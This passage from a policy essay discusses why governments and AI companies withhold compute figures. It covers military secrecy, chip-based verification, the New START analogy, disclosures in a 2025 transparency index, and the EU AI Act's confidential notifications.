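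Governments have a serious reason to keep their military compute secret. Declaring it could help an enemy judge the size of a programme and choose targets. It might also reveal how much a government relies on a particular supplier.

Governments could declare national totals without locations. A total would reveal fairly little, but it would also be of little use, because the same chips can run a payroll system or train a cyberweapon. Governments could also share reports only with each other, as many parties to the biological weapons treaty already do. That would keep the reports from journalists and the public, but defence ministries usually worry more about other governments.

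*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more technical answer, in which features built into chips, or devices attached to them, would confirm that a state was following an agreed rule without exposing its models or data. Many of these tools have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices or hidden a way to spy through them.

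New START is the best evidence that secrecy need not rule out reporting, since two hostile governments told each other how many warheads individual missiles carried. But each could already see the other's silos from space, and both wanted the information. An AI agreement would lack the first advantage, because satellites can locate a data centre but can't show what it is being used for. Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to reports on how governments use their compute but a much weaker one to national totals, which would at least give other states a figure to question.

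### Hiding details from rivals

Reports of computing power fit the prediction that companies first stop disclosing details useful to rivals. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index named their compute provider, which is of little use to a competitor, but only two disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. In the 2024 edition, several companies had revealed compute figures for the first time.

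Commercial advantage also explains some disclosures, as companies seem willing to give a figure when it makes them look efficient or powerful. DeepSeek, which became famous for training a strong model cheaply, had the third-highest compute score in the index. Its model reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. OpenAI publishes its total power capacity, which may impress investors, but keeps the compute for each model secret.

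Energy use is a poor test of the prediction because companies could withhold the figures either to avoid embarrassment or to keep rivals from estimating their chip-hours. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models, but either motive would explain that.

The confidential notifications in Europe are a better test of why developers publish so little about their compute. Rivals should not see them, so a company that is silent only because of competition has no reason to hold back. If developers notify the Commission promptly and count their compute fully, rivalry probably explains their public silence. If they notify late or choose the narrowest way of counting, they are probably also trying to avoid regulation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the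 AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, but it does not give the number of notifications. The Commission could publish that number, and how many arrived on time, without revealing any company's compute.
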